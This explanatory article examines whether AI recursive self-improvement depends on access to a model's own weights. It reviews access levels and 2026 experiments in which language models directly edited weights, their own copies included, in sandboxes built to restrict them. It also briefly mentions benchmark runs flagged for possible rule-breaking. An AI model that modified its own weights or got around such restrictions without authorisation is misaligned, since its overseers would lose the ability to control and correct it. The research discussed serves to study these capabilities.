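# How Much AI Self-Improvement Depends on Access to the Model's Own Weights

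## Self-improvement, weights and the kinds of access

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system builds a better version of itself or a better replacement, which is then more able to build the next one. An early picture of such a system was a program that rewrites its own code. In a modern language model, the closest thing to that code is the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers, and the model can work without being able to read them. An AI system can also train on text it wrote, improve the software around it, or do the research that leads to a new model. These routes require different kinds of access to the weights, and some may require none.

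### Weights, training and scaffolds

A neural network is a long sequence of multiplications and additions, with some simple nonlinear steps between them. In a language model, the input is text cut into pieces called tokens, and the output is a probability for every token that could come next. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers the network multiplies by, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The activations are the intermediate results, which change with every input. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) counts 752,393,024 weights, in 320 blocks called tensors, in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that researchers used in several weight-editing experiments in late 2026. At two bytes each, these weights take up about 1.5 gigabytes.

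Training sets the weights. Take a toy network with a single weight, w, which turns an input x into the output wx. If w is 2, the input is 3 and the right answer is 9, the network outputs 6, and the squared error is (6 − 9)² = 9. The gradient is the direction in which a small change of the weights most increases the error. With one weight, it is the slope of the error, 2(wx − 9)x = −18, and training takes a small step in the opposite direction. With a step size of 0.05, w moves from 2 to 2 + 0.05 × 18 = 2.9, the output becomes 8.7 and the squared error falls to 0.09. A real training run does this for millions or billions of weights at once, over many examples. A program separate from the model, called the training job, has to load the weights, compute the gradient and store the new values.

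Most AI systems in use include more than a model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines the scaffold, or harness, as everything around the model that turns it into an agent: prompts, tools, memory, and the code that controls when to call the model and when to stop. An agent works in a loop, taking in the results of its last action and choosing the next. Since the scaffold is ordinary text and code, an agent can edit it with the same tools it uses on any other file. A model is called frozen if its weights stay the same while the scaffold is edited.

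A successor is a newly trained model that takes over the work of the model that helped make it. It may differ in size and design, in which case none of its weights corresponds to a particular weight in its predecessor.

### When improvement is recursive

A model that repairs something in its own weights and then scores higher in mathematics has improved. It has taken a step in a recursive loop only if it is also better at finding the next change, which the mathematics score does not measure. Here q(S) is how well a system S does its ordinary tasks, and g(S) is how well it produces improvements. A series of systems S₀, S₁, S₂, … shows repeated improvement if q keeps rising, but recursion also requires g to rise and that rise to contribute to later gains.

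Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) also hold that repeated optimisation does not by itself establish recursive improvement. Their survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, shares its main title with that of Chen and colleagues. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, adopt the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between weak and strong recursive self-improvement. The weak kind raises performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns, while the strong kind improves the capacity to improve. They judge that no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong kind.

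Many researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" more loosely. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) searched for papers with the phrase or a close variant in the title or abstract, up to mid-October 2026, and found 114 studies that ran an improvement loop and evaluated the result. Of these, 90 called their own loop or system recursive self-improvement. Yet in nearly all such systems, according to *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), the part that proposes changes stays the same from round to round, so the system gets better but the method of improving it does not. Such experiments can show that a route yields gains, but they are weak evidence that the gains compound.

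An AI improving another system is also distinct from self-improvement. In the first experiments on direct weight editing, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B. The edits made the small model better at mathematics but did not change GPT-6 Astra's own editing ability. Such work becomes part of a self-improvement loop only if its results are used to improve the editor, for example if developers apply a resulting technique to it.

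Successors complicate this, because there too the system doing the work is different from the one that is improved. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, still uses "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The usage is defensible because the successor takes over the work of improvement, so a gain in ability in one generation is used to improve the next.

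### The picture of a program that rewrites itself

The statistician Irving John Good wrote about both ideas, the machine that reworks itself and the machine that builds a better machine. In a 1951 book review, quoted on the stafforini.com page *recursive self-improvement*, he guessed that a machine would cross the line from inferior to superior intellect if it "could do its own programming". His better-known argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that such a machine could design better machines, and he concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and expected ultraintelligent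 machines to design the later ones. The argument holds even if none of these machines ever inspects its own circuits, because each one only has to design a better successor.

Self-access became part of the mechanism itself in the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, set out as a mathematical design. The machine begins with a program p that has two parts. One part deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs. It starts from axioms that describe the hardware, what the designer knows of the environment, the program p itself, and a utility function, typically the reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

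u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the current state of the machine, including its program, Env is the state of the environment, r is the reward at each time step, t is the current step and T is the last. The searcher generates candidate rewriting programs together with attempted proofs. It looks for a proof that running a candidate now gives higher utility than leaving p as it is. When it finds one, the machine runs that candidate, which may replace any part of p, including the proof searcher.

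The machine has to be able to read itself because it must compare each rewrite with "leaving p as it is". The unmodified program would go on searching and might find a better rewrite later, so a proof that a rewrite is worth making now must account for everything the present program could still do, which requires an exact description of that program. This requirement lets Schmidhuber prove that each accepted rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources. However, the machine must pass over every improvement whose value it cannot prove, and Schmidhuber points out that some environments and utility functions would prevent it from ever proving that an improvement is worth making.

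Today's systems no longer rely on proofs. They try a change and measure the result, as Zhang and colleagues also observe, which doesn't require information about their own internal workings. Much of the original reason for self-access was to make proofs possible, so that reason no longer applies.

Zhang and colleagues think a good part of it remains. They start from John von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton, a machine that carries a tape describing itself. A copier duplicates the tape, and a constructor builds a new machine from the description. Zhang and colleagues prove that any finite, self-contained program able to direct a complete modification of itself must likewise hold a description of its whole self and an interpreter for that description. They conjecture that sustained recursive improvement requires the same. For a bare language model, the description would have to cover the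 weights, though they say it need not be a literal copy of every number.

The proof depends heavily on the assumption that the program is self-contained. A language model in a company's data centre is not, because the stored weights, the training code and the tests all lie outside it, and it can use them through tools without holding a description of them. Similarly, the copier in von Neumann's design duplicates the tape without interpreting the symbols on it. The theorem establishes what a closed program needs in order to reach any possible version of itself, but not what an AI agent with a training cluster needs in order to improve.

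### Levels of access

The most developed vocabulary for access comes from work on AI audits, in which outsiders examine a model on its owner's terms. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access (inputs and outputs), grey-box access (some internal information, such as the probabilities from which the model samples) and white-box access (weights, activations, gradients and further training). For self-improvement, it helps to divide white-box access further, because training a model, reading its internals and editing them directly allow different methods of improvement.

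| Level of access | What the holder can do | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Send inputs and see the answers | Collecting the model's answers, as test results or as training data |
| Token probabilities | See how likely the model found each candidate token | Noticing in one query that a right answer has become likelier while the model still gives a wrong one |
| Training interface | Submit data and settings, then query the trained model | Making a change in behaviour last without any prompt |
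| Reading weights and activations | Inspect the stored numbers and the intermediate results | Tracing a failure to a particular component |
| Writing arbitrary values | Replace any weights with chosen numbers | Making a precise change directly, without finding training data that would produce it |

Without access to token probabilities, a system looking for small signs of progress would use most of its compute on sampling. It could estimate the probabilities from outputs alone by asking the same question repeatedly, but an answer with a probability of one in 100,000 turns up about once in 100,000 tries.

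The levels of access are not strictly ordered. A company can sell a training interface that hides token probabilities. A program can write random values into a network without reading any, and in *Same Fix, Different Weights* the editing model received the original weights as read-only arrays, with a separate function for saving replacements. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the user can run arbitrary processes on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. They say this allows everything white-box access does except taking the model away, including gradient-based methods, further training and the study of internal mechanisms. A developer can therefore give an agent nearly full use of the weights without giving it the weight file.

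*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) proposes ranking kinds of access on a single scale, by how close each brings its holder, resources aside, to being able to reproduce the system from scratch. The scale suits auditing better than self-improvement, where the aim is to surpass the present system. White-box access typically doesn't include the training data, as the same paper notes. Casper and colleagues classify data, source code and documentation separately, as "outside-the-box" access. For an AI system that is trying to build a successor, these could easily be worth more than the current model's weights.

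### Whose weights

A level of access needs to be specified for a particular model, because an agent may be able to overwrite every weight in a model it has downloaded while having no access to itself beyond its own outputs. For example, *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tests how well language models read, repair and write the weights of other networks, from control programs with about 2,000 weights to language models with 7 billion. None of these tasks requires a model to have access to its own weights.

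A running model's weights are the numbers it uses to compute its next answer. Overwriting them changes the model immediately, including how well it can propose the next change. Changing a copy of the weights doesn't affect the running model until someone loads the copy instead.

An older or smaller relative of the model shares some of its design and training history. Lessons from experiments on the relative, such as that a certain mix of training data helps, may carry over to the agent's own model, though edits to specific weights generally will not. An agent can also practice and develop methods on an unrelated open-weight model (one that anybody can download), but with less assurance that the results will transfer. A successor has no weights when work on it begins. Once its training has started, an agent can have full access to the successor's weights without having access to its own.

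### Computing with weights and reading them

A model uses its weights for every token, which puts their effects into the activations but doesn't give the model their values to inspect, list or quote. In the toy network above, anyone can recover the weight by dividing the output, 8.7, by the input, 3, because there is only one weight and one multiplication. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the signal passes through 24 layers and each output depends on a huge number of weights together, so no such simple division can recover them.

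To read its weights, a model needs a tool that opens the file and puts values, or facts about them, into its input. Zhang and colleagues find no established evidence that deployed language models can access or control their own weights, and note that the weights exceed the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, by orders of magnitude. Even at one token per number, Qwen3.5-0.8B would need 752 million tokens to read all its weights. In practice, a model therefore has to work from samples and summaries, or write code that analyses the arrays. In *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5-0.8B edits itself, seeing at most 64 values from a tensor it has picked, along with statistics such as the mean.

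Zhang and colleagues review mixed evidence on whether a model can know itself through introspection. One group found that a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. Another group tested 21 models and attributed apparent self-knowledge to general similarity between models. Both studies concern what a model would say or do, so even the favourable result is far from showing that a model can know the values of its individual weights.

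A training job has full access to the weights, which it reads and rewrites, but the agent that requests the job may have only a training interface, through which it supplies a data file and a learning rate and gets back only the name of a new model and a test score. Saying that "the AI" had access to its weights blurs this distinction. A useful description specifies which process has permission to access the weights and what, if anything, the model gets back.

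### Dependence as a counterfactual

An improvement process can use weight access without needing it. Its dependence on that access is the difference in the rate or final level of improvement when the access changes but compute, data and evaluation stay the same. Let Q(t, a) be the system's score after time t with access a, on a held-out test whose problems played no part in finding or selecting the improvement. One can then compare how long the system takes to reach a given score with and without weight access, and the score at which it levels off in each case.

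Withholding the weights can slow a system's improvement or lower the level it finally reaches. Suppose a system starts at 40% and reaches 60% in ten days when it can read its weights and in twenty days when it cannot, and that it eventually levels off at 65% either way. Withholding the weights then halves its average speed between 40% and 60% but does not change its final level. If the system instead levelled off at 55% without access, it would never reach 60%, and describing the effect as a slowdown by some factor would be misleading.

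The system without access must be free to use its compute on the next best method. Otherwise the comparison measures the value of one technique, which can be large even when improvement as a whole hardly depends on it. The result also applies only to the model tested, because a later model may benefit a good deal from reading weights even if the current one can't make sense of them.

Real experiments rarely make exactly this comparison, though Ling and colleagues include two controls that partly do. One replaces the editing model with a random sampler that is allowed the same number of edits, which removes both the model's access to the weights and its judgement. The other keeps the editor on its original weights while only the problem-solving model changes, which tests whether an edited editor makes better edits. Isolating the effect of reading the weights would require another control,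 in which the same editor makes edits without seeing them.

An agent can launch a training run on its own checkpoint, a stored version of its weights, without reading the weights. It chooses the data, and the new checkpoint replaces the old one. Blocking the agent from reading its weights would not slow it down, but removing its access to the training interface would close this route. Under the definition, the improvement therefore depends on training-interface access to the extent that the agent cannot make up the loss elsewhere, and does not depend on reading the weights at all. It matters little who starts the job, because an engineer using the same data and settings would produce the same weights apart from random variation.

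In the second case an agent edits an identical copy of itself. Reading the copy gives the agent the same information as reading its own weights, so a rule that protects only the running model withholds nothing. Editing the copy, however, doesn't change the running model until the copy replaces it. In Ling and colleagues' procedure, each edit goes into a copy, which then answers practice questions. If the copy does well enough, it becomes the current model and proposes the next edit. This is self-editing in every sense that matters for improvement, although nothing writes to a model's weights while it runs. If nobody installs the copy, it becomes less like the agent with each edit, and the agent goes on editing with its old abilities even if the copy keeps improving.

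## Direct editing of weights by language models

Direct weight editing means setting a network's weights to new values without gradient-based training. The editor may choose the values one by one or write a program that computes them. This is the only route to self-improvement that by definition requires write access to individual weights. Until late 2026 the editors were human researchers. In November 2026 several groups reported that general-purpose language models could also edit weights directly, first in smaller networks and then in copies of themselves.

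### The rank-one edit

A language model keeps a hidden state for each token, a list of numbers (1,024 of them in Qwen3.5-0.8B) that each layer reads and adds to in turn. Within a layer, the attention block first adds information from earlier tokens, and then the MLP block adds the result of processing each token separately. Each block's last step is to multiply its internal activations a by an output matrix W and add the resulting vector Wa to the hidden state.

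A direction is a vector u of length 1 in the same space. Some directions have recognisable effects. When the hidden state moves along one of them, for example, the model may become likelier to write "Wait" and start checking its answer again. An editor who wants less of this can weaken what W writes along u:

W ← W − αuuᵀW

The row vector uᵀW gives the component of each column of W along u, and α is the fraction of that component to remove. For example, if W = [[2, 1], [0, 3]], where each inner bracket is a row, u = (1, 0) and α = 0.5, then uᵀW is (2, 1). Multiplying the column u by this row gives [[2, 1], [0, 0]]. Half of that is [[1, 0.5], [0, 0]], and subtracting it from W leaves [[1, 0.5], [0, 3]]. For activations a = (1, 1), the block's output changes from (3, 3) to (1.5, 3), so the part along u is halved and the other part is unchanged.

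Because u has length 1, uᵀ(W − αuuᵀW)a = (1 − α)uᵀWa for any matrix W and input a. The edit therefore multiplies the block's output along u by 1 − α and leaves the output at right angles to u unchanged. Setting α = 1 removes the output along u, and a larger α reverses it.

The edit has rank one because it is the product of a single column and a single row. An editor can also choose the row freely. The edit W − αuvᵀ adds −α(vᵀa)u to the block's output, so v determines which activations trigger the change and u determines what the block adds. Researchers had already designed edits of this kind by hand. *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) cites ROME (2022) and MEMIT (2023), which use formulas to compute rank-one changes that alter individual facts in a model. In the newer experiments, a language model chooses the matrix, the direction and the strength.

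### GPT-6 Astra and a model stuck in loops

Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the first of these experiments on 2 November 2026 and called the technique weight-space programming. Their best-known result concerns a fault in Qwen3.5-0.8B. In thinking mode, where it reasons at length before answering, it tends to repeat itself until it runs out of tokens. On MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, 93.0% of its responses reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, and the model scored 7.9%.

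GPT-6 Astra received the small model's weights in a Python session, practice problems from the training sets of the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, and a limited number of requests to run the model. *Same Fix, Different Weights* reports that Astra traced the looping to one direction that the MLPs of layers 15 and 19 write into the hidden state. Astra then subtracted this direction from 64 columns of the output matrix in each layer. Each column has 1,024 entries, so the edit changed 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the model.

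The MATH-500 score rose to 48.1%, and the share of responses that reached the limit fell to 33.1%. Scores on other tests also rose, from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K and from 21.0% to 62.3% on IFEval, which tests instruction following. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reports that the search for this small edit lasted 20.3 hours, though a service outage accounted for 4.7 of them. Astra ran Python code 80 times over 158 turns. The search used 50 evaluation requests, each of which could cover hundreds of examples.

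The edit seems to have repaired a fault rather than improved the model's mathematical skill. The share of responses that reached the limit fell by 59.9 percentage points and accuracy rose by 40.2, so if the edit didn't affect other responses, about two in three of those that no longer reached the limit were correct. The small model could evidently already solve these problems when it finished. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the unedited model scores 44–52% with thinking mode turned off.

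In two tests, weight edits did not noticeably improve the mathematics score of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops. Takehi and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra as the editor, and its edits raised the score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. *Same Fix, Different Weights* repeated the test with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and measured a change of −0.8 points (95% interval −1.9 to +0.2).

### How a search arrives at a direction

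In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 further searches with GPT-6 Astra on Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and published a formula for each edit. GPT-6 Astra could alter only the inner layers. In each search it could make 50 requests, either to have the model answer questions or to feed the model a fixed text and get back token probabilities and activations. Three of the searches targeted Qwen3.5-0.8B's mathematics score and produced quite different edits to the last layer's MLP output matrix.

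The most successful of the three used the vectors that a language model has for each token. The final hidden state must resemble a token's vector for that token to become likely. GPT-6 Astra averaged these vectors over five words of doubt, including "Wait", "But" and "Maybe", and over eight words of progress, including "Therefore", "So" and "Next". It subtracted the progress average from the doubt average and scaled the result to length 1 to get a vector u, which it then subtracted from column 507 of the matrix. That column is the output vector of one internal unit, so whenever the unit has a positive activation, the MLP now pushes the model away from words of doubt. The edit changed 1,023 stored values and raised MATH-500 accuracy from 8.35% to 37.80%.

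In another search, GPT-6 Astra looked for activations specific to looping. It took three repetitive pieces of reasoning and compared the average activations during the last few rounds of checking with those during the first round. It removed from the difference whatever also appeared in early checking or in productive algebra, and used the remainder as v. It built u from the vectors for "Wait", after removing any overlap with those for digits, arithmetic signs and the marker that ends the thinking, so that the edit would not suppress those tokens. This was arguably the more careful design, but the edit gained only 5.00 points while changing 1,037,572 stored values. In the remaining search, GPT-6 Astra compared the activations just before a late "Wait" with those just before the first one, and the resulting edit gained 27.30 points.

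One column and one row can specify a change to nearly every entry of a matrix, so the number of changed weights is a poor guide to an edit's effect. These three searches also show how much the outcome depends on the path a search happens to take. For IFEval, GPT-6 Astra applied the formula W − αuuᵀW to one attention head in layer 15 with α = 7. This multiplied the head's output along u by −6, and the score rose from 21.40% to 58.12%.

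The small model's different weaknesses seem to share a cause. GPT-6 Astra found the column-507 edit using mathematics problems, but the edit also raised accuracy on SciBench, a set of university science problems, by 20.10 points. The edit GPT-6 Astra found using SciBench's own practice problems raised accuracy by only 17.11 points.

Qwen3.5-9B had much less room for improvement. It already scored 97.70% on MATH-500, and the best candidate for that test gained 29.69 points on the practice questions but lost 0.35 points on the test itself. The largest gain confirmed by testing at this size was 3.03 points, on SciBench. The 1.54-point gain on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, corresponds to one more solved problem out of 65. In six of the 16 searches, GPT-6 Astra could not validate any edit and kept the original weights.

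### A 27-billion-parameter model edits itself

In all these experiments, a strong model edited a weaker one. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) instead gave Qwen3.5-27B its own weights to edit.

In each attempt, the model edits a separate copy of its weights over many turns while running on the originals. Before the first turn, it answers some practice problems and receives a report on its failures, such as how many answers ran out of tokens and how often the finished ones were right. On each turn, it writes a short rationale and takes one action. It can run Python code that reads and replaces weights, test the original or edited weights on practice problems, or read the hidden states that a chosen text produces. One available function computes W − αuuᵀW. Each attempt is limited to 200 code runs and 20 forward passes, each of which can cover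 a batch of problems.

Fan and colleagues restricted the Python session to rule out training. It turns gradients off and rejects any call that would compute them or start an optimiser. It has no graphics processor and blocks code that loads a model, so the model cannot run itself outside the 20 passes. It also rejects changes to the input embedding, the last normalisation and the output layer, as well as any edit that only rescales a whole tensor, since rescaling would act like changing the randomness of sampling.

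To compare two sets of weights, the session has both answer the same problems with the same random seeds. Let g⁰ᵢⱼ be 1 if answer j to problem i is right without the edit and 0 if it is wrong, and let g¹ᵢⱼ be the same with the edit. For m problems with n answers each, the change on problem i and the average change are

dᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ (g¹ᵢⱼ − g⁰ᵢⱼ)  and  δ = (1/m) Σᵢ dᵢ

If the model solves problem i in three of eight tries before the edit and in five of eight after it, the change in its solve rate is dᵢ = 0.25. The mean change over all m problems is δ, and its standard error is √(Σᵢ(dᵢ − δ)² / (m(m − 1))). Some problems are far harder than others, and subtracting problem by problem keeps this variation out of the comparison.

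In the original version of the experiment, the model alone decided whether to submit its edit. It submitted only one edit of its own weights under these rules. In that session, 80.5% of its initial answers had hit a limit of 4,096 tokens, while 96% of those that finished were correct. The model concluded that it reasoned correctly but failed to stop. It compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers and tried to remove the difference in late layers, where it was largest. This made the results worse. In one test, six answers went from right to wrong and only one from wrong to right.

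The model then moved to layer 8, estimated the direction again from 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers, and removed 5% of it from the layer's two output matrices. All three tests of this edit were favourable; in the last, it corrected 14 answers and spoiled four. Accuracy on the practice problems rose from 22.4% to 29.6%, but the model had used those problems to find the edit. On 490 held-out problems with eight answers each, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3% (one-sided p = 0.038). The held-out evaluation allowed 16,384 tokens per answer, four times as many as the practice tests, which left less to gain from stopping earlier.

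In a revised version, Fan and colleagues had the software test the model's edit once, on reserved practice problems that the session cannot read, before the model decides whether to submit it. In the first eight sessions under these rules, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits, two of which did significantly better than the original weights on the 490 held-out problems. The edit from session 2 gained 4.0 points and the edit from session 8 gained 6.6, both with p below 0.00001. Chance is very unlikely to explain these gains, even after correcting for picking the best of eight sessions.

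In session 8, the model raised one setting, the time-step bias, by 0.5 in every linear-attention layer, rather than making a rank-one edit. These layers carry a running memory of the text so far, and a higher bias makes the memory fade faster. After the edit, fewer answers ran out of tokens. On one held-out problem, the original model had repeated a single sentence 549 times before reaching the limit. The grading counts an unfinished answer as wrong, so an edit can score well by helping the model to stop. There is little else to gain, since 96% of finished answers are already right. The edit does help users, but it is much the same repair that GPT-6 Astra made to Qwen3.5-0.8B.

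Fan and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of the model in use rises and never falls over the eight sessions. But every session starts from the base weights, and each submitted edit replaces the previous one. If the sessions are otherwise independent, three different results would come in rising order by chance one time in six. The series shows that repeated attempts can find a better edit, but it does not test recursion, because no edited model edits itself again.

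Smaller models in the same family did badly at the same task. Qwen3.5-2B made no edit, and only 10% of its code runs worked. The 4B model added random noise to its weights, which reduced its accuracy in its own tests from 44.1% to zero, and it later withdrew. The 9B model also tried random noise, and it submitted an edit that reduced its held-out accuracy from 47.5% to zero. These failures probably had more to do with the models' editing ability than with the weights being edited, since Hu and colleagues got modest gains when GPT-6 Astra edited Qwen3.5-9B. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, which may be right, but the comparison includes only one session per smaller model on its own weights.

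### The repair of a damaged copy

In another task, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the 27B model and asked the intact model to repair it. They replaced eight rows of the MLP output matrix in layer 30 of 64 with random numbers 200 times as widely spread as the matrix's ordinary values. The damaged copy solved none of the held-out problems. They told the intact model only that some values were corrupt, and did not let it look at the undamaged weights.

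The model first read the damaged copy's hidden states, saw that they grew sharply with depth, and guessed that the fault was in the early layers. Several edits based on this guess failed. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median weight. The largest was 1,397 times the median in layer 30, and no more than 162.3 times the median in any other output matrix. Capping outliers at five times the median made more answers run out of tokens. The model then raised the cap to 15 times the median and applied it to the damaged matrix and 19 others in the early layers. This brought held-out accuracy back to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model.

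Capping the damaged matrix would have been enough. When Fan and colleagues applied only that part of the edit, the copy scored 55.0%, so the model's changes to the 19 healthy matrices lowered the score by 22 points. Even so, the benefits of the complete repair extended well beyond the text problems the model had tested it on. Across six image benchmarks, the copy's accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, which is 83% of the undamaged model's score.

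This is some of the better evidence that a model can find a fault by inspecting weights, because the decisive clue was in the stored numbers. But the clue was easy to find. Fan and colleagues used noise strong enough to break the model, which weaker noise had not done, and searching for extreme values is a natural first check for corrupted data. A fault that arises in ordinary training may not stand out this way.

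### Edited models that write the next edit

In Zhang and Li's system, SELFWRITE, the edited model becomes the next editor, which did not happen in the eight separate sessions. They started from Qwen3.8-27B and ran five generations on mathematics problems.

At the start of each generation, the current model answers 500 fresh problems four times each. The same model then analyzes these answers in eight independent sessions, each with up to 30 rounds of tool use, and ends each session by writing a program that constructs an edit. The change to any matrix is limited to rank 64 and 10% of the matrix's size. The prompt influences the model's choice of technique by suggesting a method, which is to average a layer's activations on wrong answers and on right ones, take the difference as u, and remove it with the same formula, W − αuuᵀW.

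The system grades all eight candidates on a fixed set of 500 problems, called the gate, which no editor can read. It merges the candidate with the largest gain into the weights, if that gain is above zero, and uses the merged model in the next generation. Gate accuracy rose from 73.95% to 76.45%, with successive gains of 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0 points. On 500 test problems not used in the loop, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%.

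The gate figures are too high because the gate also selects the edits. Even if all eight candidates were equally good, their measured scores would differ because the model samples its answers at random. The system picks the candidate with the highest score, which tends to be one that got lucky. Reusing the same 500 problems in every generation adds to the effect, since up to 40 candidates are compared on them over the whole run.

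The published test scores allow a rough estimate of how much a model's score varies by chance. Let q be the probability that the model gets a particular problem wrong on one try. For the original model, q averaged 23.7% over the test problems. All four tries failed on 17.4% of the problems, which estimates the average of q⁴. The variance of a single answer is q(1 − q), which equals (q − q⁴)/(1 + q + q²). The numerator averages about 0.063 and the denominator is always between 1 and 3, so the average variance is between 0.021 and 0.063. Dividing by the 2,000 answers and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points for one model's score.

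The gate should have roughly the same error. The highest of eight independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of eight edits with no effect would appear to gain about 0.5 to 0.8 points. For the best of 40, the multiple is 2.16 and the apparent gain is 0.7 to 1.2 points. The total gate gain was 2.50 points and the test gain was 1.45, a difference of 1.05, which is about what selection alone would cause.

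The 1.45-point gain on the test set is free of this bias, but Zhang and Li give no confidence interval for it. It amounts to 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. Combining the sampling errors of the original and final models gives a standard error of 0.47 to 0.82 points for the difference, so the gain is between 1.8 and 3.1 standard errors, where the usual threshold for statistical significance is 1.96. This calculation leaves out some uncertainty, because the edits will have helped on some problems and hurt on others, and the balance could differ on another 500 problems. The gain is more likely real than not, but the published figures don't establish that it is.

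Zhang and Li's results do not show that the editor improves together with the model it edits, as they claim it does. The largest gain came when the unedited model was the editor, and in the fifth generation none of the eight candidates improved on the current model, so the final model is the one from the fourth. The results are noisy enough to hide a modest trend in either direction. Testing whether editing had made the model a better editor would have required a parallel run in which the original model wrote every edit, similar to the fixed-editor control in Ling and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3.5-0.8B.

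### Small networks and language models in WeightBench

Language models have done much better on small networks. Takehi and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra repair a network that drives a simulated car, because the car kept stalling on a ramp. The model changed 3.5% of the 171,664 weights in a single reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Claude Opus 5.5 made a comparable repair to a network meant to drive a car out of a valley, raising its success rate from 0% to 100%. Claude also wrote a working Go network with 1.48 million weights from the rules of the game, without once running the network. However, every control network that Claude repaired or wrote implements a textbook controller, so part of the skill may be remembering a solution and translating it into weights.

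Marasini and colleagues measured such abilities more systematically in WeightBench, which has 42 tasks in five groups. The score is based on how much of the available improvement the model achieved. Damage to other abilities lowers it, with a 10% drop on a general benchmark reducing the score by 20%. Using the whole allowance for edit size lowers the score by another 10%, as does using the whole allowance for computation. Three of the five models scored as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1.

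| Type of task | Number of tasks | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify what a network does from its weights | 10 | 0.671 | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Repair a faulty network | 13 | 0.300 | 0.404 | 0.571 (9 tasks) |
| Recognise an impossible edit | 5 | 0.491 | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Write a network from scratch | 6 | 0.369 | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Compress a network without data | 8 | 0.177 | 0.207 | 0.220 |

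The stronger models can often identify small networks from their weights, and they can write control programs without training them. Writing from scratch separated the models most clearly, with scores from zero for DeepSeek v4-flash to 0.863 for GPT-6.1-sol. The models did poorly at repairing language models. Four of the tasks involve a reasoning loop like the one in Qwen3.5-0.8B. Of the four models that attempted them, only Claude Opus 5.5 (on three tasks) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (on one) scored above zero. No model came close to a repair computed with gradients.

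These scores are lower bounds. Runs flagged by an automated audit for possible rule-breaking score zero until a person reviews them, and 11 of Claude Opus 5.5's 77 runs were still awaiting review. For half of the 42 tasks, the reference solution, which shows that the task can be solved, relies on access the models did not have, such as gradients. WeightBench also limits how often a model can run the network it is editing, to prevent improvement by trial and error. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra's best edit of Qwen3.5-0.8B came after 50 rounds of testing. This limit may explain some of the gap between the poor repair scores and the November successes.

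The tasks on impossible edits test whether the editor can tell which failures weight editing could fix. Each task presents a model that fails at something. The editor must judge whether the model has the skill but is blocked from using it, as when a model that can do mathematics gets stuck in a loop, or whether it never learned the skill. Marasini and colleagues treat an edit as infeasible if it would have to supply knowledge that the model never had. The three Claude models scored between 0.485 and 0.500 on each task, about what random guessing would give.

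## Whether the gains from editing require reading the weights

The November experiments show that language models can make useful edits to weights, but they don't show how much of the gain depended on access to the weights. The debate about the experiments conflates three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false: that finding such an edit requires a language model, that it requires white-box access, and that a model gains something by working on its own weights rather than another model's.

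### Finding an edit without a language model

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-6 Astra's skill with weights as "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms". A day later, *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) disputed the comparison with humans. To stop a model looping, Goedecke would write examples of looping and normal reasoning, compare the model's activations on the two, and trim the weights that contribute most to the difference. GPT-6 Astra did much the same, starting from four pairs of short texts it had written. Goedecke likens editing weights to patching a compiled program by hand, and expects AI to help AI research mainly by improving training.

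Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the experiments mix two skills, reading raw weights and writing programs to analyse them. GPT-6 Astra worked from the raw numbers without tools in only three experiments, on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. In every experiment on a language model, it wrote Python programs to analyse the weights, and to repair Qwen3.5-0.8B it also ran the model on up to 50 batches of problems or texts.

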